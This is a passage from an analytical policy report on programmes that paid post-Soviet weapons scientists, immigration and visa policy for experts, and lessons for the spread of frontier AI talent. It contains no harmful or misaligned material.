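Fifty days of grant work at $20 a day paid $1,000, as much as the average Russian worker earned in 250 days, so a part-time grant could make a large difference to a family's income. However, the scientist usually spent the rest of the year at the same institute, and the agreements did not forbid weapons research there. GAO pointed out that the State Department, which ran the American side of the programme, had no formal way of knowing what grant holders did with that time.

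Some members of Congress complained that American money was helping Russia's armed forces. The National Research Council's committee found no evidence that ISTC funds supported military work. That does not fully answer the complaint, because an institute can more easily keep a bomb designer if someone else pays them for part of the year.

This is a serious defect if the aim is to keep the United States ahead of Russia, but it matters much less for nonproliferation, since a designer who maintains Russia's existing warheads does not give another country the bomb. ISTC officials said they had never intended to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union, only to reduce the risk that it would spread. The committee even preferred half-time support, partly because it encouraged openness and international collaboration.

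Biological weapons were a harder case. Russia had promised by treaty not to have any, so a grant that kept a secret team together might have preserved an illegal programme. The ISTC also had trouble reaching the relevant scientists. In the mid-1990s only 7% of the scientists it funded had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the committee thought far too few given the threat. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, and the State Department had no way to make them.

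*Combating Proliferation of Weapons* reports that the State Department told Congress its work with former biological weapons scientists had given Americans more access to several of the important civilian sites. An official who visited a laboratory and talked to its staff learned something about it even if the funded project achieved little.

### Two American programmes

The US Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, had two programmes of its own. One of them, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, supplemented scientists' pay, as the science centers did, but also aimed to create permanent private-sector jobs. It later required an American company to share the cost of each project, in the hope that the company would turn the research into a product.

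The Nuclear Cities Initiative covered the ten closed cities at the centre of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex, some of which did not appear on public maps until 1992. It tried to bring new employers to the cities and help Russia shrink the complex, rather than paying scientists directly. Unlike the other programmes, it addressed the fact that Russia had far more weapons staff than it could afford. Arzamas-16, for example, had lost about three quarters of its research funding but had hardly reduced its scientific staff.

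| | Science centers | Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | Nuclear Cities Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1994 | 1994 | 1998 |
| Run by | Boards of several governments | US Department of Energy | US Department of Energy |
| Main aim | Civilian research for weapons scientists | Research that leads to private jobs | New jobs in closed cities and a smaller weapons complex |
| Direct pay for scientists | Yes | Yes | No |
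| Money | $328.5 million by March 2001 | About $309 million by 2007 | About $16 million by December 2000 |

The Nuclear Cities Initiative had little success. A separate GAO review in May 2001 found that it had created about 370 jobs, many of them part-time, and that American national laboratories had spent about 70% of its money in the United States. Its governing agreement with Russia later expired without renewal, and the Department of Energy closed the initiative in September 2006.

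### Who got the money?

The most damaging audit was GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), which examined Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. The auditors picked 207 of the programme's 929 projects and found complete payment records for 97, covering 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472 (54%) did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction on their payment forms.

Some of them may have had weapons experience and not disclosed it. Three officials from the American laboratories said that Russian law forbade them to ask about it. Officials at the Pacific Northwest laboratory said that participants in one project had been told not to discuss their weapons work, although GAO found that the project's leader and others had declared theirs. The Department of Energy also objected that GAO had chosen the projects by judgement rather than at random, and insisted that most participants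 did have weapons experience.

Age is harder to dispute. GAO found that 972 of the 6,453 people (15%) were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed. The share who had never worked on Soviet weapons was therefore probably between 15% and 54%. The money was somewhat better targeted than the head count suggests, because people who claimed weapons experience received about $5,000 each on average, and the others about $2,900.

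A civilian project may also need people who never worked on weapons. Alessi and Lehman say the ISTC welcomed them because weapons scientists were often working outside their own field and needed help. The Department of Energy had allowed for this by requiring only 60% of the participants in each project to have weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. In one of those, the department had reviewed a list of 27 people but ended up paying 152.

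Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited or interviewed said the programme helped them to recruit and keep young scientists. Managers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory defended this by saying that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. But if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that bomb designers' skill can die out when they train no successors, helping a weapons institute to hire young people could preserve that skill.

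Arnaudo reports in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some institutes in the programme were also supplying technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran, which was a more immediate concern for some members of Congress. The institutes sold their services through an official Russian project, so no scientist had to emigrate. Grants to individual scientists do little to prevent sales that the government itself approves.

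### Few lasting businesses

The Department of Energy reported that Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had created 2,790 long-term private jobs, but GAO could not confirm many of them. The figures came from companies and institutes, and nobody checked them. Managers at one institute that had reported 350 jobs said that no more than 160 people there had worked on the products, most of them part-time. The department credited another project, on thorium fuel for reactors, with 510 jobs. More than 400 of those had depended on a second contract from the department, and by 2007 no more than 12 people still worked on anything related to the project. Even if the total of 2,790 were right, the programme would have spent about $110,000 per job, though the money also paid for research.

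The science centers had the same difficulty. In 1996 the National Research Council's committee judged that the ISTC had met its main goal of offering civilian work, but had only limited success in moving scientists into a market economy. Most of the scientists had never had to find out what a customer wanted, and Russian industry, the natural buyer, had almost no money for new technology.

One exception was a researcher at a Moscow institute who had started a company that made laser measuring instruments and had more orders than he could accept. Larger foreign companies became ISTC clients later, and The Scientist's *From Russia, with Labs* listed Boeing, BASF and Samsung among them. They mostly bought research from existing institutes, which gave the institutes income but turned few weapons scientists into entrepreneurs.

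### Did grants change what scientists would do?

Most of the early evidence came from people who had received grants. For the 1996 assessment, which the Defense Department commissioned, committee members visited or met representatives of 13 institutes with ISTC funding and talked to about 100 scientists. They found good research and grateful researchers, and concluded that these people were less likely to leave. They may well have been right, but they had no comparison group, and a scientist considering an Iranian offer would have been very unlikely to mention it to an American committee.

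Officials knew this was a weakness. In 2004 the White House budget office gave the State Department's programme full marks for its purpose and design but 60% for results, according to *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*. The budget office also wanted the department to track how the grants affected scientists' attitudes.

Ball and Gerber (2005) made the first systematic comparison in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. They asked whether the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work.

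About a fifth said they would, or 21% according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball. Among grant holders the share was 12%, compared with 25% among everyone else. The gap is too large to be a fluke in groups of about 300. (The numbers do not quite fit together, because two equal groups at 12% and 25% would give 18% or 19% overall, so Ball and Gerber may have adjusted some of them for other differences between the scientists.)

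Grants may not have caused all of that gap. Scientists with good English and friends in the West were more likely to win Western grants, and they may already have been less interested in Syria. Unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison than people who never applied, but the published summary combines the two groups. The State Department also paid for the survey through the programme under evaluation, and Ball worked at Livermore, which took part in related programmes.

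A bigger gap in the survey was that it left out the people who designed nuclear weapons, because Russia's atomic ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. Scientists in the sample who had done weapons-related research were as willing to go as the others, which suggests the result might apply to bomb designers too. However, scientists who said they would consider a job might not have taken one.

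Even so, suppose that grants did halve the share of willing scientists, from 25% to 12%. A foreign government that needs experts in three fields and approaches one person at random in each would find all three willing about 1.6% of the time at the higher rate and less than 0.2% of the time at the lower one. A government that can safely approach a hundred people in each field would find someone willing at either rate. So grants would help most in places where recruiters had trouble reaching scientists, such as the closed cities.

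### The Soros grants

*Saving Soviet Science* (2017), by the economist Ina Ganguli, provides stronger evidence about cause and effect, though from a different programme. It examines the International Science Foundation, which the financier George Soros set up in December 1992 with $100 million of his own money. While the ISTC was still waiting for the Russian parliament, the foundation gave $500 emergency grants to more than 20,000 scientists. To qualify, a scientist needed at least three recent papers in leading journals.

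Ganguli compared scientists who had just enough papers to qualify for a grant with those who just missed the cut-off, because the two groups should be much alike except for the money. For scientists near the cut-off, the grants more than doubled the number of papers they later published and made them more likely to stay in research. These effects lasted for years.

This shows that a small payment at the right moment can change a scientist's career. It also suggests that speed matters, because the foundation needed only a list of publications, whereas an ISTC project needed approval from several governments. But the foundation wanted to save good science and did not check who was dangerous. Its rule also favoured people who published openly, which many weapons scientists could not do.

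Keeping weapons scientists in science may not be the right goal for nonproliferation. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that tens of thousands of Russian weapons specialists had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen, while few had sold secrets. A bomb designer who sells furniture for ten years loses touch with the work and with the colleagues who know the other parts of it, while a grant keeps his skills fresh. But a bitter former designer with a failing shop may be easier to tempt than one with a salary and foreign colleagues, and the authorities may not notice if someone approaches him. The science centers' founders chose to keep scientists in view, which seems sensible for the few who knew the most but may have been unnecessary for the rest.

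### How many would have left?

Nobody found a mass departure of scientists to hostile states. The National Research Council's committee knew of no confirmed case of a scientist with crucial weapons knowledge going to one, although it heard rumours about North Korea and China. In *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, a master's thesis based on published sources, Shalkovskyi (2002) concluded that very few chemical and biological weapons experts had emigrated, but that Iran and Syria had hired some. Dennis mentions another known case, the former Soviet scientist who taught Iran about detonators. Secret recruitment would leave few traces, so the true number is probably higher.

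Defenders of the programmes regard the small number as a success. Alessi and Lehman call the ISTC a safety valve that helped to prevent a "hemorrhage" of weapons scientists. Bellona (2008), an environmental group that follows Russia's nuclear industry, judged that Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had apparently worked, since little nuclear know-how that could be traced directly to Russia had reached hostile countries. But the evidence would look the same if hardly any scientists had wanted to go.

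The timing of the grants gives some reason for doubt. US-funded science center projects employed only 114 senior scientists in 1994 and 333 in 1995. If poverty alone were enough to send large numbers of weapons scientists to Iran or North Korea, they should have started leaving in 1992 and 1993, before the ISTC had paid anyone. The ISTC's count grew faster, to about 12,500 people by March 1996, but it included junior staff and projects from all funders, and may have included people whose projects had barely begun.

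The committee gave two other reasons why so few left. The Russian government still controlled the movements of people with security clearances, especially in the closed cities, and most of the scientists wanted to live and work in their own country. The committee admitted that it could not measure either factor.

Still, the programmes may have influenced scientists before paying them. Scientists knew from 1992 that a center was coming, and the committee thought even those without grants took some hope from it. Exchange visits and the Soros money also arrived early. By the late 1990s, when pay at some laboratories was months late, the ISTC was supporting many thousands of people. Officials at many of the institutes in GAO's 2007 audit said American help had mattered most in those years.

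There is also a reasonable case for funding the science centers without proof that they worked. The American contribution averaged a little over $20 million a year, and one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could have done great harm, so officials could justify the cost even if they thought the centers only slightly reduced the danger. However, this argument gives no basis for deciding when to end the funding.

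### Russia leaves

The Department of Energy had no plan for ending its programme. Russia's economy had grown by about 6% a year from 1998 to 2007. Staff at 14 of the 22 institutes in GAO's audit said salaries now arrived regularly and there was little danger of scientists moving to hostile countries. A senior Russian nuclear official said the programme was no longer relevant. One Ukrainian institute had a new marble foyer and a collection of fine art, though the Department replied that a donation had paid for the renovation.

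The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay their staff and attract other funding. The Department of Energy kept supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had graduated. It also expanded its programme into Iraq and Libya, which one official described as a way to keep the programme relevant. Libya's government was already paying its former weapons scientists, so the Department of Energy concentrated on converting their facilities. By May 2007 it had spent about $934,000 on Libya, 97% of that at American laboratories.

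President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010. Russia gave formal notice the following year and left in 2015, after the remaining projects had finished. The center moved its headquarters to Astana, Kazakhstan, and continued to work with other former Soviet republics.

Russian officials said the ISTC had done its job. The original emergency had largely passed, since the state could again pay its scientists. Another reason, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, was that Russian scientists had lost political power, so many of those who valued the center could no longer influence the government. Others had never trusted the center. As early as the mid-1990s, some Russian officials and institute directors complained that it let foreigners steal Russia's best ideas, and staff at Arzamas-16 worried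 that its inspectors might be looking for weapons secrets.

The withdrawal did little to reduce the West's direct influence over scientists' pay, because the Russian government already paid them. The greater loss was of contacts and visits, which were the main way outsiders learned what was happening at sites such as the former biological weapons institutes. The Ukrainian center stayed in Kyiv, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, its largest funder in the early years, to leave it along with dozens of other international organizations.

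### When redirection worked

Redirecting the scientists was cheap in the 1990s because they were so poor. A grant of twenty dollars a day was five times the average Russian wage, and few legal jobs in Russia could match it. Once ordinary salaries recovered, the same grant was just a welcome extra, and the institutes began to use it for their own purposes, such as recruiting.

The funders also had some idea where to find Soviet weapons scientists, who worked at known institutes, many of them in closed cities. Their government could certify who they were. Identification was never exact, however, and because nobody knew the total number of senior scientists, GAO could only estimate that American grants had reached between 12% and 32% of them. As Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention showed, money can easily go to other people when a programme relies on participants to describe their own past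 and measures success by the number it has paid.

Redirection also needed a host government that wanted it. Russia approved each project, exempted the grants from tax and let auditors in. Where the defence ministry refused, as at the four biological institutes, funding did not help, and when Russia lost interest the ISTC had to leave Moscow. Russia also restricted the movement of people with clearances, so the grants supported an existing system of control and have never been properly tested without one.

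Most of the scientists preferred to stay at home anyway. In Ball and Gerber's survey, three quarters of those without Western grants would not consider working in any of the four countries. Grants could make it easier for such scientists to stay, but the National Research Council's committee did not expect grants to stop a determined spy.

Finally, somebody else had to take over the payments. New companies were supposed to do so, but few did. Instead it was mostly the Russian government, which by 2007 had large reserves and was promising to invest heavily in nuclear energy and aerospace. The grants had covered a gap of about ten years until the scientists' old employer could afford them again. If the government's finances had not recovered, the funders would have had to keep paying or accept that the danger would return.

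## What happens when a country opens or closes its doors to scientists?

The science centers paid weapons scientists to stay where they were, but in October 1992, a month before the agreement on the Moscow center, the US Congress invited some of them to leave. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* offered permanent residence to scientists and engineers from the former Soviet republics who had worked on defence projects or had expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. The Act waived this visa category's normal requirement of a job offer from an American employer, so a missile designer could move first and look for work afterwards.

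### A visa for weapons scientists

Congress set a limit of 750 people, not counting spouses and children. The Immigration and Naturalization Service explained in *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1995) that the aim was to keep these experts out of "the employ of hostile governments". The Service therefore read the Act narrowly. A medical researcher who had developed an agent usable in germ warfare might qualify, but an engineer at a nuclear power plant generally would not.

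Applicants had trouble proving what they knew. Those with the most dangerous expertise had worked in secret, and colleagues who vouched for them risked punishment at home. Poverty also gave many unqualified people a reason to apply, and the Service received letters that falsely credited some of them with weapons expertise. The Service began asking for applicants' Soviet work-record books and let agencies such as the CIA vouch for people who could not get testimonials.

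About 450 scientists used the Act before it expired in October 1996. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005), the rule for a later version of the programme, reports that about 300 of the original 750 visas went unused. Congress revived the programme in September 2002 for four more years and raised the total to 950. Applicants now needed a letter from the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which they requested from the coordinator for science centers, whose office already knew many of the scientists. But the new rule took effect only in May 2005, sixteen months before the programme ended again.

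By the estimates GAO used, the first version of the Act admitted at most 1.5% of senior Soviet weapons scientists, far fewer than American grants reached. Most scientists who moved to America came by ordinary routes. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (Ganguli, 2014) cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to America in the 1990s.

Even 450 people could have mattered if they were the right ones. A visa also lasts longer than a grant, and Iran would have struggled to recruit a bomb designer whose children were at school in California. Since the United States already had every capability these people could bring, admitting them created no new nuclear power. The same offer from a country without nuclear weapons would have looked like recruitment for a weapons programme.

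The policy's weakness is that the people who most wanted to live in America were probably among the least likely to work for Iran or North Korea. Nobody has shown that any of the 450 would otherwise have gone to a hostile state.

### Qian Xuesen

The case of Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older sources) is the standard warning against expelling an expert. He arrived at the California Institute of Technology in 1936, joined a group of students experimenting with rockets, and was on the founding team of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year the government withdrew his security clearance and arrested him as a suspected Communist.

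The authorities released Qian after two weeks but kept him in the country under surveillance for five years and barred his research, as Macmillan's *The American Promise* recounts. They deported him in September 1955. According to Seton Hall University, immigration officials never found documentary proof that he was a Communist, and his politics did not affect the final decision. The US government had secretly traded him for American prisoners held in China.

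China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy in 1956. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960 and fired one with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

American intelligence later exaggerated what Qian had taken to China. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing claimed that he had worked on the Titan missile and carried its technology with him. Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, points out that the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, the month after Qian left. By then he had also spent five years away from secret work. He still had a deep understanding of rockets and the ability to train and organise other people, and he offered these to a government that was ready to spend heavily on missiles.

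Qian's case shows that an expulsion can give a rival a leader it lacked, but not how much time China gained. The 1960 missile was a copy of a Soviet one, which Moscow had supplied along with drawings and advisers, and China had other foreign-trained scientists. China would very likely have built missiles without Qian, though perhaps years later. The case is also famous because it turned out so badly for the United States. Textbooks leave out the Chinese engineers who left America in the same period and achieved little, so Qian's case alone isn't enough to estimate the usual harm from an expulsion.

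### German chemists and Soviet mathematicians

Economists have studied whole groups of émigrés to find the usual effect. One group left Germany after April 1933, when the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors. Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, compared chemical fields in which these émigrés had patents with fields in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on what the dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933, when they could not have been planning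 for America, and found an increase of 71%. They think the first figure was too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the best fields. Du Pont, for example, turned away the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates shrink most after accounting for each field's earlier trend, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The émigré chemists mattered most as teachers and colleagues. Their own patents explain little of the increase, because they took out only 157 between 1920 and 1970. The gain came from inventors new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes in the study. Americans already working in the fields did not become more productive. People who had invented something with an émigré became more active after 1940, and so did those people's own collaborators, well into the 1960s.

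The arrival of Soviet mathematicians was less good for their American colleagues. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), identified 1,051 mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. These 336 were among the best, averaging 18 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8 for those who stayed. Decades of isolation had also given Soviet mathematicians different specialities. They wrote more papers on integral equations than Americans did, but very few on statistics. The newcomers therefore competed with some Americans far more than with others, and Borjas and Doran could compare the two groups.

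An American mathematician whose earlier work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose work had no correlation with it. The average American published 6.8 papers in that time, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as about a third. Few people can have lost that many, though. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers. Some Americans left research or moved to weaker universities. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the missing American ones, but there was no sign that they increased the total output of American mathematics by much.

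Individual Americans still gained a good deal. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, knew a body of work on such problems.

The two studies probably differ because jobs were scarce in mathematics but not in chemistry. Universities had a fixed number of mathematics posts, and 12% of new American doctorates in the subject were unemployed in 1991. Chemical companies could expand, and no one limits the number of patents. Frontier AI companies can also create jobs, and the pay they offer suggests that they want more good people. But their chips are limited, so a newcomer's experiments may delay someone else's. Frontier AI will probably resemble chemistry more than mathematics as long as companies keep buying more chips.

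In *Immigration and Ideas*, Ganguli (2015) tested whether Soviet émigrés brought ideas as well as labour. She paired Soviet-era papers by scientists who later moved to the United States with similar papers by scientists who did not. After the move, Americans cited the émigrés' old papers more often. In the 2012 version, which had 1,224 pairs, the increase was about 0.03 citations per paper per year. It began about two years after the move and faded within a few more years. The effect was clearest in chemistry and the life sciences, and weak or negative in mathematics and physics.

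These papers were old, and Ganguli left out citations by the émigrés themselves, so even a small increase is some evidence that people carry ideas with them when they move. She also found a larger effect for papers that Americans could already read in translation. Apparently, an émigré colleague gets people to read work they had ignored. AI researchers put papers online immediately and read each other's work across borders, so an émigré has less to add by drawing attention to published work. Émigrés' knowledge of research that companies no longer publish would matter more, but citations can't measure how it spreads.

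### What the old country loses

All three studies measure effects in the receiving country, but nonproliferation depends on whether the programme that loses an expert gets weaker. Fabian Waldinger studied this at the German universities. According to Moser and colleagues' summary of his work, departments that dismissed scientists produced less research for a long time afterwards, mostly because they hired weaker replacements. Remaining colleagues did not become less productive, but doctoral students did worse without their professors.

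Losing experts does little immediate damage to what a research group can do, but it does more harm to the next generation of researchers. In the 1930s, Germany lost over a sixth of its academic chemists within a few years. Visa policy has never drawn away nearly as large a share of China's scientists, and Chinese universities can replace the people who leave much more easily than German universities could then.

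More importantly for proliferation, the dismissals also helped the United States become the first nuclear power in 1945. Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller helped start the Manhattan Project and worked on it. Admitting them was a success by the racing test but did badly on the nonproliferation test, because it helped take the number of nuclear powers from zero to one. The same emigration brought Klaus Fuchs to Britain, and he later spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. But refusing foreigners would not have kept the bomb secret, because Theodore Hall, who also spied for the Soviets there, was born in New York.

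### Jobs that move abroad

Governments that refuse visas to skilled workers usually want companies to hire citizens instead. In *How do restrictions on high-skilled immigration affect offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon (2024) studied what American multinationals did when they could not get H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. She used two features of visa policy, which the Cato Institute (2020) describes in a summary of her work. The first was a sharp cut in the annual number of visas in 2004, which hurt the companies that relied on them most. The second was the lottery that the government holds when there are too many applications. Because luck alone decides which companies lose, a difference between winners and losers is good evidence that the visa refusals caused it.

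Both methods showed that companies short of visas employed more people at their foreign branches and opened branches in new countries. Foreign employment rose 27% more at companies that depended heavily on H-1B workers than at others, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Restricting Immigration Leads US Employers to Move Jobs Elsewhere*. The American Bazaar reports that companies moved an average of 0.3 jobs abroad for every H-1B position they couldn't fill. Most of the jobs went to China, India and Canada, and the effect was concentrated in companies that do a lot of research and can do their work anywhere.

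An American company's branch in China can train people who later work for its competitors. Many of the people who later led Chinese AI companies worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, including Zhang Yaqin, who ran it before he became president of Baidu. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such laboratories in China, so a frontier job that leaves California today is more likely to go to London, Zurich or Toronto, where it does less to spread capability to a rival.

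Glennon tracked companies, so her results don't show what happened to the people who were refused. Some surely took the new jobs abroad. Others may have joined a competitor, the outcome a nonproliferation official would most want to know about.

### The China Initiative

A country can also close its doors to scientists who already work there. In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or positions, and several failed. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department ended the campaign in February 2022.

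*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) estimated departures from the affiliations scientists listed on their papers. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions for another country rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share of them who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Together, these figures imply that moves to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760.

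The China Initiative can't explain all of this. Departures were already rising before 2018, though they rose faster afterwards, and Chinese universities were offering better laboratories and more money. The last two years of the data also overlap with the pandemic. But the survey Xie and colleagues ran in the winter of 2021–22 suggests that fear played a part. Of some 1,300 Chinese-American academics who answered, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Frightened academics had more reason to respond, so these shares may be too high.

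Losing scientists through fear of prosecution is particularly bad for nonproliferation because they had already spent years learning in American laboratories. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Shi and colleagues found that young scientists whom China had recruited from abroad later published more than comparable colleagues who stayed overseas, mainly because they got more funding and larger teams. Fear of prosecution therefore helped China gain researchers who could soon do more there than in America.

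The case of Charles Lieber, a leading nanotechnology expert at Harvard, shows that ancestry was not the only issue. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Like Qian, he lost his place in American science before he moved to China, where he took up a chair at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025.

### Current visa and recruitment rules

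Proclamation 10043 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they have links to an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", an effort to use civilian technology for the armed forces. President Trump signed it in May 2020, President Biden left it in place, and it has no expiry date. The US government has never published a list of these institutions. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year.

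The rule is narrower than a ban on Chinese students, but it excludes applicants based on where they studied rather than what they could learn or do. It also applies where there are few secrets to protect, since most university research is eventually published. A student refused for having attended a military-linked university may well do a doctorate there instead.

The H-1B visa affects researchers at a later stage. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new applications for workers outside the United States. The requirement lasts twelve months and can be extended. A federal judge upheld the payment that December. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security adopted a rule that changes the lottery for the 85,000 visas available to companies each year. The rule enters applicants up to four times, with more entries for those whose wages are higher for their occupation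 and area.

These changes matter least to the richest AI companies. The $100,000 charge is less than a day's pay for the researcher to whom Meta reportedly offered $250 million. It is about a fifth of the top salary at METR, and more than a year's pay for most university researchers. Universities don't have to enter the H-1B lottery, but the charge applied to them too, making it harder for them and nonprofit evaluators to hire from abroad. Foreign students who moved to an H-1B visa without leaving the country were exempt from the charge, so the main route into American AI companies stayed open.

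The United States gives out about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for family members. People born in any one country can normally receive only 7% of them, or 9,800, whatever their current citizenship. As a result, Indian-born applicants with advanced degrees wait more than a decade for permanent residence, and Chinese-born ones wait several years. They can usually extend their temporary visas in the meantime, so few have to leave, but they depend on an employer's sponsorship, which makes it harder to start a company. Strategists who want the United States to win an AI race would deplore that, while those who want fewer frontier developers would see an accidental benefit from a system that treats people unfairly.

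China, by contrast, introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young foreigners with a background in science or technology. As with the American Act of 1992, applicants don't need an employer to sponsor them, but the published rules left it unclear whether they could take an ordinary job. The visa could eventually help Chinese companies, though they still employ few foreign researchers.

European governments mostly offer money. The European Commission announced €500 million for 2025 to 2027 through Choose Europe for Science, and the European Research Council doubled its extra start-up money for scientists who move to Europe, to €2 million each. The Commission's fund covers every field of science for three years and is only slightly more than twice what Meta offered one person, so it is more likely to attract a professor than a leading model builder. Canada has had more success by moving quickly.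 In July 2023 it offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, and applicants filled all the places within two days.

Europe and Canada have few frontier developers, and an AI researcher who moves there to join a university adds little to anyone's ability to build a dangerous model. For nonproliferation, this makes them better destinations than a well-funded rival. This would change if their governments used the recruits to start their own frontier companies, as some European politicians would like to do.

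### Would refusing visas slow the spread?

The argument for refusing visas is that training foreigners creates experts who may go home, while supporters of granting them argue that most stay and that refused applicants are still talented. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, which allows a rough comparison, ten of 100 Chinese researchers in America had gone back to China six years later.

Suppose Washington had refused all 100, and 20 had gone to Europe or Canada while 80 stayed in China. China would have had 80 of these researchers instead of the ten who returned. Refusal would have left its laboratories weaker only if each returnee contributed more than eight people who trained at home. If half of the 100 had gone to other countries, each returnee would still have had to contribute more than five. DeepSeek's staff trained largely in China, which makes so large a difference seem unlikely on average.

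One of the ten returnees, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, so averages may be the wrong measure. If he could not have started the company without his American doctorate, his visa contributed more to proliferation than the other nine combined. But he had already studied at Tsinghua and might have started a similar company anyway. No visa officer could have identified him as a future founder when he was a student, so the United States could have kept him out only by refusing many people like him.

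The comparison also assumes that the number of experts is fixed. American universities train some people who would never have learned as much elsewhere, so admitting them may increase the number of capable researchers in the world. That was a stronger reason to refuse them when China had few good doctoral programmes in AI. Immigrants can also found new AI developers in the host country. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of both OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, was born in the Soviet Union and grew up in Israel and Canada. People who think every additional frontier laboratory is dangerous would count that against admitting foreign scientists.

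On balance, the evidence favours admitting foreign scientists if a government wants to strengthen its own research. There is also good reason to think that refusals and suspicion move some talent and work abroad. The evidence on whether admission slows other countries down is much weaker. The German universities suffered, but they lost their people through mass dismissal. None of these studies measured secrets or the ability to build a dangerous model.

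Data from the H-1B lottery could fill part of this gap. Until the new rule favored higher wages, the lottery chose applicants at random, so in most years it must have refused some AI researchers and accepted similar ones. Someone with access to the records could trace both groups and count how many of those refused went to a Chinese developer, an American company's office in Toronto or a different line of work. Nobody has published such a study, so officials who refuse an AI researcher a visa must guess where that person will go.

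## What happens when experts are stopped from leaving?

A company or government worried about where an expert will go can try to stop the expert from leaving. Most restraints are milder and let experts travel, but limit what they may disclose, whom they may work for or what they may see. The harshest kind is an *exit control*, a state measure that stops or deters an expert from leaving the country.

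| Measure | What the expert may not do | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy duty | Take or disclose particular information | As long as the information stays secret |
| Non-compete clause or paid notice | Join a rival | Up to a year or two |
| Deemed-export licence | See controlled technology without a licence, if a foreigner | As long as the person stays a foreigner |
| Limit on employers | Work on certain projects abroad | Until the rule or the person's nationality changes |
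| Travel approval | Go abroad without permission | As long as the person is on the list |
| Exit ban | Leave the country at all | Months, years or no stated limit |

The milder measures mainly protect explicit knowledge, so the measures that could best contain tacit knowledge are the ones that restrict people most.

### What a leaver may take

American trade-secret law does not tie people to an employer. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can order someone to return files and can set conditions on a new job, but cannot forbid the job altogether. Any conditions must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely on what the person knows. Linwei Ding's remaining convictions, for example, all concern files he took from Google.

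Judges can limit the work an engineer does for a new employer, as a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models, sold about $7 million of shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files before resigning. Within a week, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, but hiring a rival's engineers is not enough to break the law, even if some of them took files. The same judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged any theft or used stolen secrets.

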